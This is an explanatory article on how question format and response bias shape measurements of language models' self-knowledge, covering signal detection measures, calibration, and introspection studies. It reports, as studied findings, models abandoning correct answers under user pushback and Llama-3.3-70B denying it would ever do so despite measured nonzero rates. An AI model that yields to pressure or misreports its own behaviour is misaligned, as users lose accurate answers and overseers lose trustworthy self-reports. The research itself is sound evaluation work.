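# How the format of a question changes what language models appear to know about themselves

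## What does it mean to measure a model's self-knowledge?

A language model's self-knowledge is the information it can use about its own answers, behaviour or internal states, whatever the source of that information. Researchers measure it by asking the model about itself and comparing the reply, called a self-report, with what the model does. The method is attractive because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and asking a question takes little effort. But the result depends on the format of the question as well as on the model.

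In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the model got a question right, they insisted in the next message that a different option was correct. They measured how often the model then dropped its correct answer in each subject. They also described this situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would give way. It answered 0 for every subject, but the measured rates differed from subject to subject.

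They then showed the model the exam questions one at a time and asked how likely it was to give way on each. This time the answers varied. Averaged by subject, they correlated with the measured rates at +0.20, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The new question also gave the model more information, so the gain is not purely due to the format. The average of *other* models' measured rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama-3.3-70B anything, correlated at +0.37. Whether this model knows when it gives way therefore depends on which question we count and which baseline we compare it with.

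### Three objects of self-knowledge

A model might know whether an answer it has given is correct. Researchers can check the answer against an answer key, and the only difficulty is grading. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but answers in the model's own words need a grader, which can make mistakes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had to recompute every analysis after finding that an automatic grader rejected correct answers when they appeared in a longer sentence. The error affected wordy models most, and it distorted the measure of self-knowledge as well as the exam score. One model's confidence had seemed the most informative of the four tested, but it ranked third once the grading was corrected.

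A model might also know how it would behave, such as whether it would refuse a request or change its answer if someone edited the prompt. The answer key for such questions has to come from measuring the model's own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, call this key the behavioural ground truth. To label the question "would this edit change your answer?", they run the original and edited prompts several times each and write "yes" if the most common answers differ. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, first asks a model whether it will refuse a request, then sends the same request in a fresh conversation so that the model cannot simply act in line with a prediction it has just made. Each request comes in several phrasings, and the share that the model refuses shows whether a refusal is firm or borderline.

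The repetition matters because models usually pick their words with some randomness. If a model gives way 30% of the time and the researcher tries 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance, so even a perfect self-prediction would look inaccurate. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate, for each model and test, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise, and drop cases with too little reliable variation to predict. They also treat the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off as two subjects, since the setting can change its behaviour.

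Self-knowledge is hardest to measure when it concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to reply. The researcher has to create a known internal state to check the model's reports against. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this by injecting a known concept. He records the activations that a prompt in capital letters produces, subtracts those that an ordinary control prompt produces, and adds the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In control trials, he asks the same question without injecting anything, to measure how often the model falsely reports an injected thought.

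Lindsey requires a model's report about its own state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The influence must also not pass through text the model has already written. A model that reads its own odd sentences and concludes that something is wrong with it fails this last requirement.

Other researchers compute a label from the model's activations and have the model predict it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a label may be predictable from the prompt alone. If so, a correct prediction is no evidence that the model read its own internal states.

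A single question can involve more than one of the three objects. "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" calls for both a prediction of the model's own answer and a judgement of whether that answer is true. A model could predict its answer exactly and still misjudge its chance of being correct because it has the facts wrong.

### The formats

An elicitation format is the full form of the question. The answer type is its most visible part, and the table gives one sample question for each common type.

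| Answer type | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | If a user disputed your answer to this question, would you change it? |
| Multiple choice | Which of these three objections would be most likely to change your answer: A, B or C? |
| Paired comparison | Would you more often drop a correct answer in A, a question about law, or B, a question about astronomy? |
| Numeric rate | Out of 100 such disputes, in how many would you drop a correct answer? |
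| Free text | Write the reply you would give to this user. |
| Decision | Will you answer this question yourself or pass it to a teammate? |

Yes/no, multiple choice and paired comparison are all forced choices, because the model must pick one of the options given. In a decision task, the model doesn't have to describe itself. If it passes on the questions it would have got wrong and answers the rest, those choices are evidence of what it knows about itself.

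Two questions of the same type can still differ in format, and each of the following differences can change the answers. In their paired comparisons, Blandfort and Pawar try versions with and without a third option, "EQUAL", and swap the order of the two situations on half the runs in case the model favours whichever comes first. For the numeric question, they try adding a sentence that asks how the model would actually act, not what the questioner may want to hear.

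### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of reports that match the ground truth. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 20 and complies with 80. It had predicted refusal for 16 of the requests it refused and 8 of those it complied with. Its predictions were right for 16 + 72 = 88 requests, so its accuracy is 0.88.

That sounds good until one tries the rule "it never refuses", which is right 80 times out of 100. A rule of this kind, which predicts the behaviour without consulting the model, is a baseline predictor, and skill is what the model adds to it:

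skill = score of the self-reports − score of the baseline predictor

Here skill is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08, out of a possible 0.20. A benchmark by Zeng and colleagues reports this difference for each of its tasks. The figure is only as meaningful as the baseline, because a better baseline rule, such as "it refuses whenever the request mentions weapons", would lower the measured skill.

Accuracy also mixes up two things that signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, pulls apart. One is discrimination, how well the predictions separate the requests the model refuses from those it answers. The other is response bias, a leaning towards one prediction whatever the request. The calculation needs the hit rate, which is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted (16/20 = 0.80), and the false alarm rate, the share of answered requests for which it predicted refusal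 (8/80 = 0.10). Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, d' = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A d' of 0 means the model predicts refusal equally often for both groups. The criterion c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = +0.22. The model leans towards predicting compliance when c is positive and refusal when it is negative.

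Suppose a second model has the same 20 refusals but predicts refusal far more often, with 19 hits out of 20 and 25 false alarms out of 80. Its d' is 2.13, practically the same as the first model's. Its criterion is −0.58, and its accuracy is only 0.74, which is worse than the rule that never predicts refusal. The two models separate the cases about equally well, but one has positive skill and the other negative skill because their biases differ. Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, a model that never predicts refusal has no d' unless the researcher adjusts its rates slightly away from those limits.

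Reports that come as numbers need other measures. For correctness the number is a confidence. It may be a stated confidence, which the model writes out, or a token confidence, which the researcher computes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The usual test of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave it. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

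ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because the formula takes absolute values, it hides direction. This model is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one. The signed bias, average confidence minus average accuracy, is 0.78 − 0.71 = +0.07, which is overconfidence on balance.

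The standard measure of a confidence score's discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

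Suppose a model gives its correct answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so AUROC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and the hundred answers in the ECE example have an AUROC of only 0.56. A paired comparison measures the same quantity without numerical confidences, by having the model pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right.

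For behaviour that varies across situations, such as giving way in law and in astronomy, researchers often use the correlation across conditions. With pᵢ the predicted and yᵢ the measured rate in condition i, and p̄ and ȳ their averages,

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Suppose a model gives way at rates of 10%, 20% and 60% in three subjects and predicts 2%, 4% and 12%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the predictions are on average 24 percentage points too low. If the model predicts 0% for all three subjects, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is 0. This happened with Llama-3.3-70B's flat denial. Blandfort and Pawar score such cases as 0, reasoning that a constant prediction gives no usable ordering.

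### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Cacioli imagines a Model A that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no help in finding the wrong answers. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.16, but its AUROC is a perfect 1, which makes it more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

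*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which someone reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but is still massively overconfident.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. With a set of marked answers, a researcher can make Model B's calibration perfect by relabeling its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0%. Relabeling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same number. Poor calibration may therefore reflect how a model uses the scale rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Poor discrimination is stronger evidence that self-knowledge is missing, though it can also come from the format, for instance when a model rounds everything to the same few values.

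Servajean and Servajean point out that a model with more evidence about the task has more to base its confidence on, so better discrimination, measured by a higher AUROC, may reflect better knowledge of the questions rather than better self-knowledge. To correct for this, they estimate meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need on the task to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divide it by the model's actual d'. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the available information. Cacioli replies that this works only when the task is a choice between two alternatives. Open questions offer no such choice, and treating them as if they did pushes the ratio towards 1 by construction. For open questions, he prefers to measure the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that is removed by knowing the model's confidence.

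### Accurate self-prediction and privileged access

All these measures compare a model's report with the truth, but none of them shows how the model arrived at it. Zeng and colleagues note that a model might get a question right on their own benchmark by consulting its own internals, by picking up hints in the wording, or by knowing what language models tend to do.

Privileged access is a narrower notion: self-knowledge that an equally informed outside observer could not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) traces the term to philosophy of mind and illustrates it with hunger, which a person knows about in a way that others do not. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe a case without privileged access. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly reports that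 he has a fever, but anyone in the room could have done the same. They reserve the word "introspection" for a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the computation because an outsider with enough of it could probe the model's internals directly. The model's process only has to be more reliable than the outsider's, so a model could have privileged access and still predict itself rather badly.

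Researchers compare a model with an outsider in several ways. Song and colleagues give a second model the first model's prompt and output and ask it the same question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses what it calls the standard test, which trains one model on records of its own behaviour and a second model on the same records, then has both predict the first model's behaviour in new cases. If the first model does better, it may be drawing on something that isn't in the records. Running the test in both directions helps rule out that one model is simply the better learner. Blandfort and Pawar add a control that takes less work, in which they ask the same model the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

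Singh and colleagues argue that even outperforming the outsider would not establish that a model introspects in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would use information that no reader of the prompt has, but the program would not represent anything about its own states as such. They want evidence that a model does represent its own states as such, and they doubt that accurate reports alone can ever provide it.

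How much this matters depends on what the self-prediction is for. Someone who only wants a forecast can use an accurate self-prediction whatever its source, though there is little reason to ask the model if an outsider forecasts equally well. But learning something from a model that no outside test would reveal requires the model to have privileged access. The +0.37 for Llama-3.3-70B does not settle whether it has any, because the average of the other models drew on measured behaviour that Llama-3.3-70B never saw. It does mean that a correlation of +0.20 can arise without any knowledge specific to that model.

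## Why would the same knowledge score differently in different formats?

When a model answers a question about itself, it turns what it knows into a reply that the format allows, and the researcher turns that reply into a score. Either step can change the score while the knowledge stays the same. Response bias is one cause, and its effect is the easiest to calculate.

### One signal, three scores

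Suppose users dispute a model's correct answer to every item in a test, and the model changes its answer on half the items and keeps it on the other half. The model also has an internal signal, a number that tends to be higher on items where it will change its answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the usual assumptions that the signal is normally distributed on each kind of item, with the same standard deviation for both. Let the signal average 0 on items where the model keeps its answer and 1.5 on items where it changes it, measured in standard deviations. The distance between these averages, called d', is 1.5.

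Asked "Would you give way here?", the model needs a threshold above which it says yes. The neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 0.75, and the criterion c is the distance from there. With c = +1 the threshold is 1.75, so the model says yes only when the signal is strong. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. Then

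hit rate = 1 − Φ(1.75 − 1.5) = 0.40

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(1.75 − 0) = 0.04

share of yes answers = (0.40 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.22

accuracy = (0.40 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.68

The 0.96 is the share of stand-firm items on which the model correctly says no. It gives way on 50% of the items but admits to 22%, so it seems to deny the behaviour.

With c = −1, the threshold drops to −0.25. The hit rate rises to 0.96 and the false alarm rate to 0.60, so the model answers yes on 78% of the items and seems to overclaim. Its accuracy is (0.96 + 0.40) / 2, which is again 0.68.

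For a paired comparison, the researcher shows the model two items, one of each kind, and asks on which it would more often give way. If the model has no preference for either position, it picks the item with the higher signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1.5. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent signals add up. The model is right whenever the difference is above zero:

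accuracy = Φ(1.5 / √2) = Φ(1.06) = 0.86

| Format | Share of yes answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, c = +1 | 22% | 68% |
| Yes/no, c = 0 | 50% | 77% |
| Yes/no, c = −1 | 78% | 68% |
| Paired comparison, no position bias | – | 86% |

Removing the bias raises the score from 68% to 77%, which is only half of the full rise to 86%. The other half comes from the paired format, which gives the model two signals to compare and guarantees that exactly one item is a yes. A score of 77% in a neutral yes/no test and a score of 86% in a paired comparison therefore reflect the same self-knowledge.

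Paired comparisons can also be biased. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, describe the problem in perception tests, where people say which of two intervals contained a faint stimulus and may favour one interval. In our example, suppose the model picks the first item unless the second item's signal is at least 1.5 higher. It is then right 98% of the time when the correct item comes first and 50% when it comes second. Swapping the order on half the runs gives an average of 74%, which is fairer than 98% but still understates the signal.

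The assumption that the curves are equally wide may well be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used token confidence as the signal and compared its distribution for correct and wrong answers from three small, older models. The curve for correct answers was wider in all 42 conditions. In the most unequal condition, the curve for wrong answers was 0.52 times as wide.

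When the two distributions have different widths, d' depends on response bias. Suppose the ratio of the widths is 0.6 and accuracy on the paired comparison is still 86%. The d' calculated from the yes/no answers will be 1.9 if the model's threshold produces 4% false alarms and 1.1 if it produces 60%, even though the signal is the same. Neither accuracy on unbiased pairs nor AUROC depends on the threshold.

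### Which way do models lean?

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit known as acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this in five models, including GPT-4o, using nine tasks about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral form, such as whether a clause is "Valid" or "Void", and several yes/no forms, such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" An acquiescent model would accept the first option more often in the yes/no forms than in the neutral form.

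The opposite happened in English. GPT-4o chose the second option on 37% of the questions in the neutral form, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", on 63% in the plain yes/no form. The other four models also gave this answer more often in the yes/no form. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

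The question about disagreeing fits this conclusion less well. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, so to be consistent it should have answered "no, I don't disagree" 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times. Braun counts that as a lean towards "no" because it exceeds the 1,265 times that GPT-4o chose the second option. But all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. In both yes/no forms, their answers moved away from the option that the question named, which looks more like a lean towards rejecting statements. It could also be a preference for whichever option comes first, since the neutral form always listed the same option first and the yes/no forms removed that advantage.

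Telling these explanations apart requires varying the word, its position and its meaning separately. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. He asked each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in another version replaced the two words with the letters A and B. He reports each bias on a scale from −1 to +1.

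Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position as the second option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased at −0.08, but when the options were letters, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the answer that meant yes, regardless of its letter or position. A test that only reversed the question would have made Luna look like one of the least biased models. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias.

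The size of the effect also depends on the items. Huang models the chance of choosing a given course of action as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to +1, m is how far the wording pushes it, s is how gradually the model's choice changes with its stance, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Suppose m = s = 0.3. When the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%. When it is nearly certain (θ = 0.9), they give 98% and 88%. A test of clear-cut dilemmas would therefore make this model look far less biased than a test of borderline ones.

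Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended the comparison to six languages and eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read short moral stories and answered opposite questions about them, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", by 0.11 on average. With a lean of that size, for example, a model might answer "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time but "no" to "Was it right?" 82% of the time.

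The lean hardly affected which stories the models judged more harshly. Huang and colleagues averaged the two wordings, which cancels the lean, and then compared formats story by story. The median correlation between free sentences and choices between two lettered statements was 0.92. Here the format changed the level of the answers much more than the ranking of the stories, as a shift in the criterion would.

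The text around a question can also move the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They counted a refusal as a "yes" to the question "Is this request unsafe?" After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8% of the variation in d'. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. For a model with d' = 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, such as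 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because they were tested on only about 30 requests per prompt.

None of these four experiments included questions about the models themselves. They show that recent models have sizeable biases that differ from model to model, so a researcher can't apply the same correction to every model's self-reports. The researcher has to estimate each model's bias from its own self-reports, as Gondil does by calculating c from a model's predictions of its own refusals.

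### Different chance levels

A model that guesses will be right half the time in a paired comparison, a quarter of the time with four options, and almost never in free text. Raw accuracies from different formats are therefore hard to compare, and subtracting the chance level doesn't solve the problem.

If the signal again has d' = 1.5 but the model must pick the one situation in four where it would give way, its accuracy falls from 86% to 70%, because a high signal on any of three wrong options, rather than just one, can mislead it. Rescaling both scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 gives 0.71 for two options and 0.60 for four, so the model still looks worse with four. Only a calculation that accounts for how many signals the model compares, such as converting both scores to d', recovers the same 1.5 from each.

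### Cues in the options

Listing options can also give the model information it would otherwise have to come up with. If a researcher asks which of three objections would be most likely to change its answer, the model only has to recognise the right one. In free text, it would have to think of the objection itself. Similarly, people can recognise a name at once even when they couldn't recall it.

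Recognizing the right answer is still a form of self-knowledge, but the options can also reveal the answer to someone who knows nothing about the model. If two of the objections are weak and the third is strong, such a reader will pick the third. The score then depends more on how the researcher wrote the options than on what the model knows about itself.

The effect of recognizing an answer is hard to isolate on factual questions. In Cacioli's experiment, the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no training as a chat assistant, answered 59% of trivia questions correctly in its own words at the lowest temperature (the least random setting). It answered 80% of a subset of those questions correctly when choosing from four options. Lucky guesses could account for about half of that gap, and errors in grading the free answers could account for much of the rest.

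Cues can also mislead models. When Huang and colleagues offered two lettered statements, the models tended to choose the one that repeated a term from the question (an effect of +0.08 on average) and the one listed second (+0.05). Models might therefore choose "I would refuse" more often when asked "Would you refuse this request?" than when asked "Would you help with this request?" Swapping the order of the options would not remove that difference, because the repeated word moves with its statement.

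### Coarse and fine answers

Suppose a model gives way in 30% of samples on every item in a test. A researcher first asks it whether it would usually give way, and counts the answer as correct if it matches what the model does in most samples. The model answers "no" on every item and scores 100%. The researcher then asks how often it would give way. The model answers "0%" on every item, which is 30 percentage points too low.

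Both scores are correct. When a model is asked whether it gives way most of the time, "no" is the right answer for any rate below 50%. The first test therefore cannot distinguish a model that correctly estimates its rate at 30% from one that estimates 0%. Llama-3.3-70B estimated 0% in every subject. If Blandfort and Pawar had asked only whether it would usually give way, its denial would have counted as correct in every subject where the measured rate was below 50%.

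The perfect score also depends on the researcher knowing the true majority. With five samples per item, a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time will appear in three or more samples for about 16% of items. The researcher would label those items "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score only about 84%. A model that answered "yes" 30% of the time, to match its real behaviour, would score even lower, though its answers would better reflect how often the behaviour occurs.

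Coarse answers can also hide differences between models. Huang and colleagues tested whether they could recognise a model from its pattern of judgements in another language, after removing what all the models had in common. With lettered statements, the closest match was the same model in 39 of 48 cases. With free sentences, this fell to 15, against 5 expected by chance. They suggest granularity as one explanation, because 81% of the story scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale, against 49% with letters, which leaves less room for individual differences. They have not tested this directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that free text always gives the richer measurement.

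### Room to reason before answering

A model that must answer in one word has little opportunity to reason first. If it has room to reason about whether it would refuse a request, it can draft a reply and check whether the draft is a refusal. The draft gives it information it lacked in the one-word format, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the model already had the knowledge and couldn't show it in one word.

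Reasoning can change response bias too. In Huang's experiment, it weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" from −0.91 to about −0.21. Its effects on other models were mixed. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the second option but kept its preference for a particular word. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but the simple yes/no comparison hardly changed, so this effect would have been missed using that comparison alone.

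A model's reasoning setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much it reasons. On "low" effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies. To tell whether reasoning changed a self-report, researchers have to record how much reasoning the model produced.

### Errors in reading the answer

Some differences between formats come from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt wordings each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording when it was scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the options. When another model instead read and marked Gemma-2's replies, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

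The problem was rigid scoring, which automatic scoring can avoid. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model judge's. Some of the variation was real, though. When human markers checked a sample of answers, 27% of the questions had answers that were right under some of the twelve wordings and wrong under others.

Free-text answers are especially prone to such errors. In Cacioli's trivia experiment, a human check of 1,200 judgements found that the automatic grader missed 30.1% of correct answers, mostly because its list of accepted answers was incomplete. In a test of self-knowledge, a model that was rightly confident in one of those answers would appear overconfident.

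A "yes" to a negative question, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", can mean "yes, it was wrong" or "yes, you're right that it wasn't", and which meaning a model's "yes" carries varies with the language and the phrasing. Huang and colleagues asked models to begin with yes or no and then finish the sentence, and scored the opening word and the sentence separately. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

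The sentences came from the same replies as the opening words, so the model's judgement can't have changed between the two scores. Among the conflicts they checked, stronger judges agreed with the sentence score in 93–96% of replies to negative questions. For plain questions they agreed with it only about half the time, so some of the 3.3% is the first judge's error.

Free-text answers can agree well with other formats when they are classified carefully. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do in each dilemma and had two other models classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with numerical ratings of the same actions.

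*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different result, obtained with STONIC, another test of models' values. The median correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to concrete situations was only 0.04. Huang kept the dilemmas the same and changed only the form of the answer, but STONIC's comparison also changed the subject matter, from general statements about values to particular situations, so the low correlation can't be attributed to the answer format alone.

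## Do models predict themselves better by choosing, by giving a number or in free text?

Some studies of self-prediction offer the model a choice, some ask for a number and some ask for free text. Their results disagree, but the researchers also trained the models differently and asked them about different things.

### Predicting one property of an answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. One question began "Suppose you were asked the following", quoted a request for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and asked for the second character of the response. The researchers then sent the request alone in a separate conversation, with randomness at its lowest setting. If the model answered "Togo", the correct self-prediction was "o". Other questions asked whether the output would be an even or odd number, or whether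 the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

They asked for a property of the answer because a model can correctly predict its whole answer without using any information about itself. When asked "What would you output, given this prompt?", it can ignore the first half of the question and respond to the prompt.

Without extra training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score about as well. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On datasets they had kept out of the training, accuracy rose to 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3% respectively.

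To test whether models have privileged access to information about themselves, the researchers trained other models on the same records. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, 17 points below Llama's own score. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's own score. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

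In a further experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The accuracy for the new behaviour varied greatly with the property:

| Property to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
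| Whether the answer takes a certain ethical stance (yes/no) | 76.0% |
| Whether the answer is among certain options (yes/no) | 66.4% |
| First word | 43.6% |
| Second character | 33.8% |
| Third character | 24.9% |

Accuracy is highest on the yes/no questions, at 66.4%, but these are also much easier to guess. Naming the right word 43.6% of the time may well take more self-knowledge.

The own-model advantage also depended on the behaviour being predicted. When Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", it reached 74.5%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. The trained models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the behaviour was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write.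 Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally works out the start of its answer and uses that to predict the property it was asked about, which would be impossible for a whole story. If so, the successful questions have more in common than their format, because they all concern very short answers.

### Choosing between two sentences

Song, Mahowald and Hu (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025) tested 21 open models without any extra training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". For each pair, they computed how much more probable the model found one sentence than the other. They also asked the model about the pair using eight prompts, five that forced a choice between the sentences and three that asked for a separate judgement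 of each. They swapped the positions of the options and averaged the results.

The models were mostly right about which sentence was grammatical, whether the researchers used the models' probabilities or their replies. But the two methods often disagreed on individual pairs of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25.

To look for privileged access, Song and colleagues compared each model's replies with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A model tends to match itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it, so they adjusted for how similar the two models' probabilities were. After that adjustment, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. The cleanest comparison is between OLMo-2 models that differ only in the order in which they saw the training data. Each model's replies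 tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked the other models' probabilities. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result on Wikipedia, news, nonsense sentences and random words.

### Why the two studies disagree

Separating trained from untrained models resolves part of the disagreement. Before training, Binder and colleagues' models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer, which fits the null result from Song and colleagues. Researchers still dispute whether the advantage after training reflects privileged access.

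Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage in self-prediction because they didn't control for similarity between models. Llama and GPT-4o are so different that each may learn the other's habits poorly, however many examples it sees. Testing in both directions doesn't answer this objection, because both models could have this difficulty. Neither group trained sibling models, such as the OLMo-2 variants, on one another's behaviour, which would be a decisive test.

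The questions also differed. Five of Song and colleagues' eight prompts are about English, for example which sentence is grammatically correct, and only three are about what the model would produce. If a model assigns a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence but answers the grammar question correctly, its answer conflicts with its own probabilities and counts against it. Such prompts could hide some self-knowledge, though this objection doesn't apply to "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The ground truth differed too. Binder and colleagues compared predictions with what the model wrote, while Song and colleagues compared answers with the probabilities of sentences the model might never write.

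Format alone is an unlikely explanation. Binder and colleagues asked yes/no questions as well as asking for a word or character, and the own-model advantage held for most properties, except in GPT-3.5. So a two-way choice doesn't necessarily remove the advantage. But nobody has put Song and colleagues' sentence pairs into Binder and colleagues' format, or the reverse, so we don't know how much format contributed.

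### Nine tasks in four formats

The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues covers the most formats. It has one yes/no task, two multiple-choice tasks, four numeric tasks and two free-text tasks. The items come from datasets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming exercises (HumanEval), safe and harmful requests (WildGuardTest) and questions designed to reveal social bias (BBQ). Most tasks involve an edit to the prompt, such as adding "Hint: The correct answer is 42."

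The formats often come with different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of format. For example, predicting whether an edit will change an answer takes a different skill from writing an edit that changes it.

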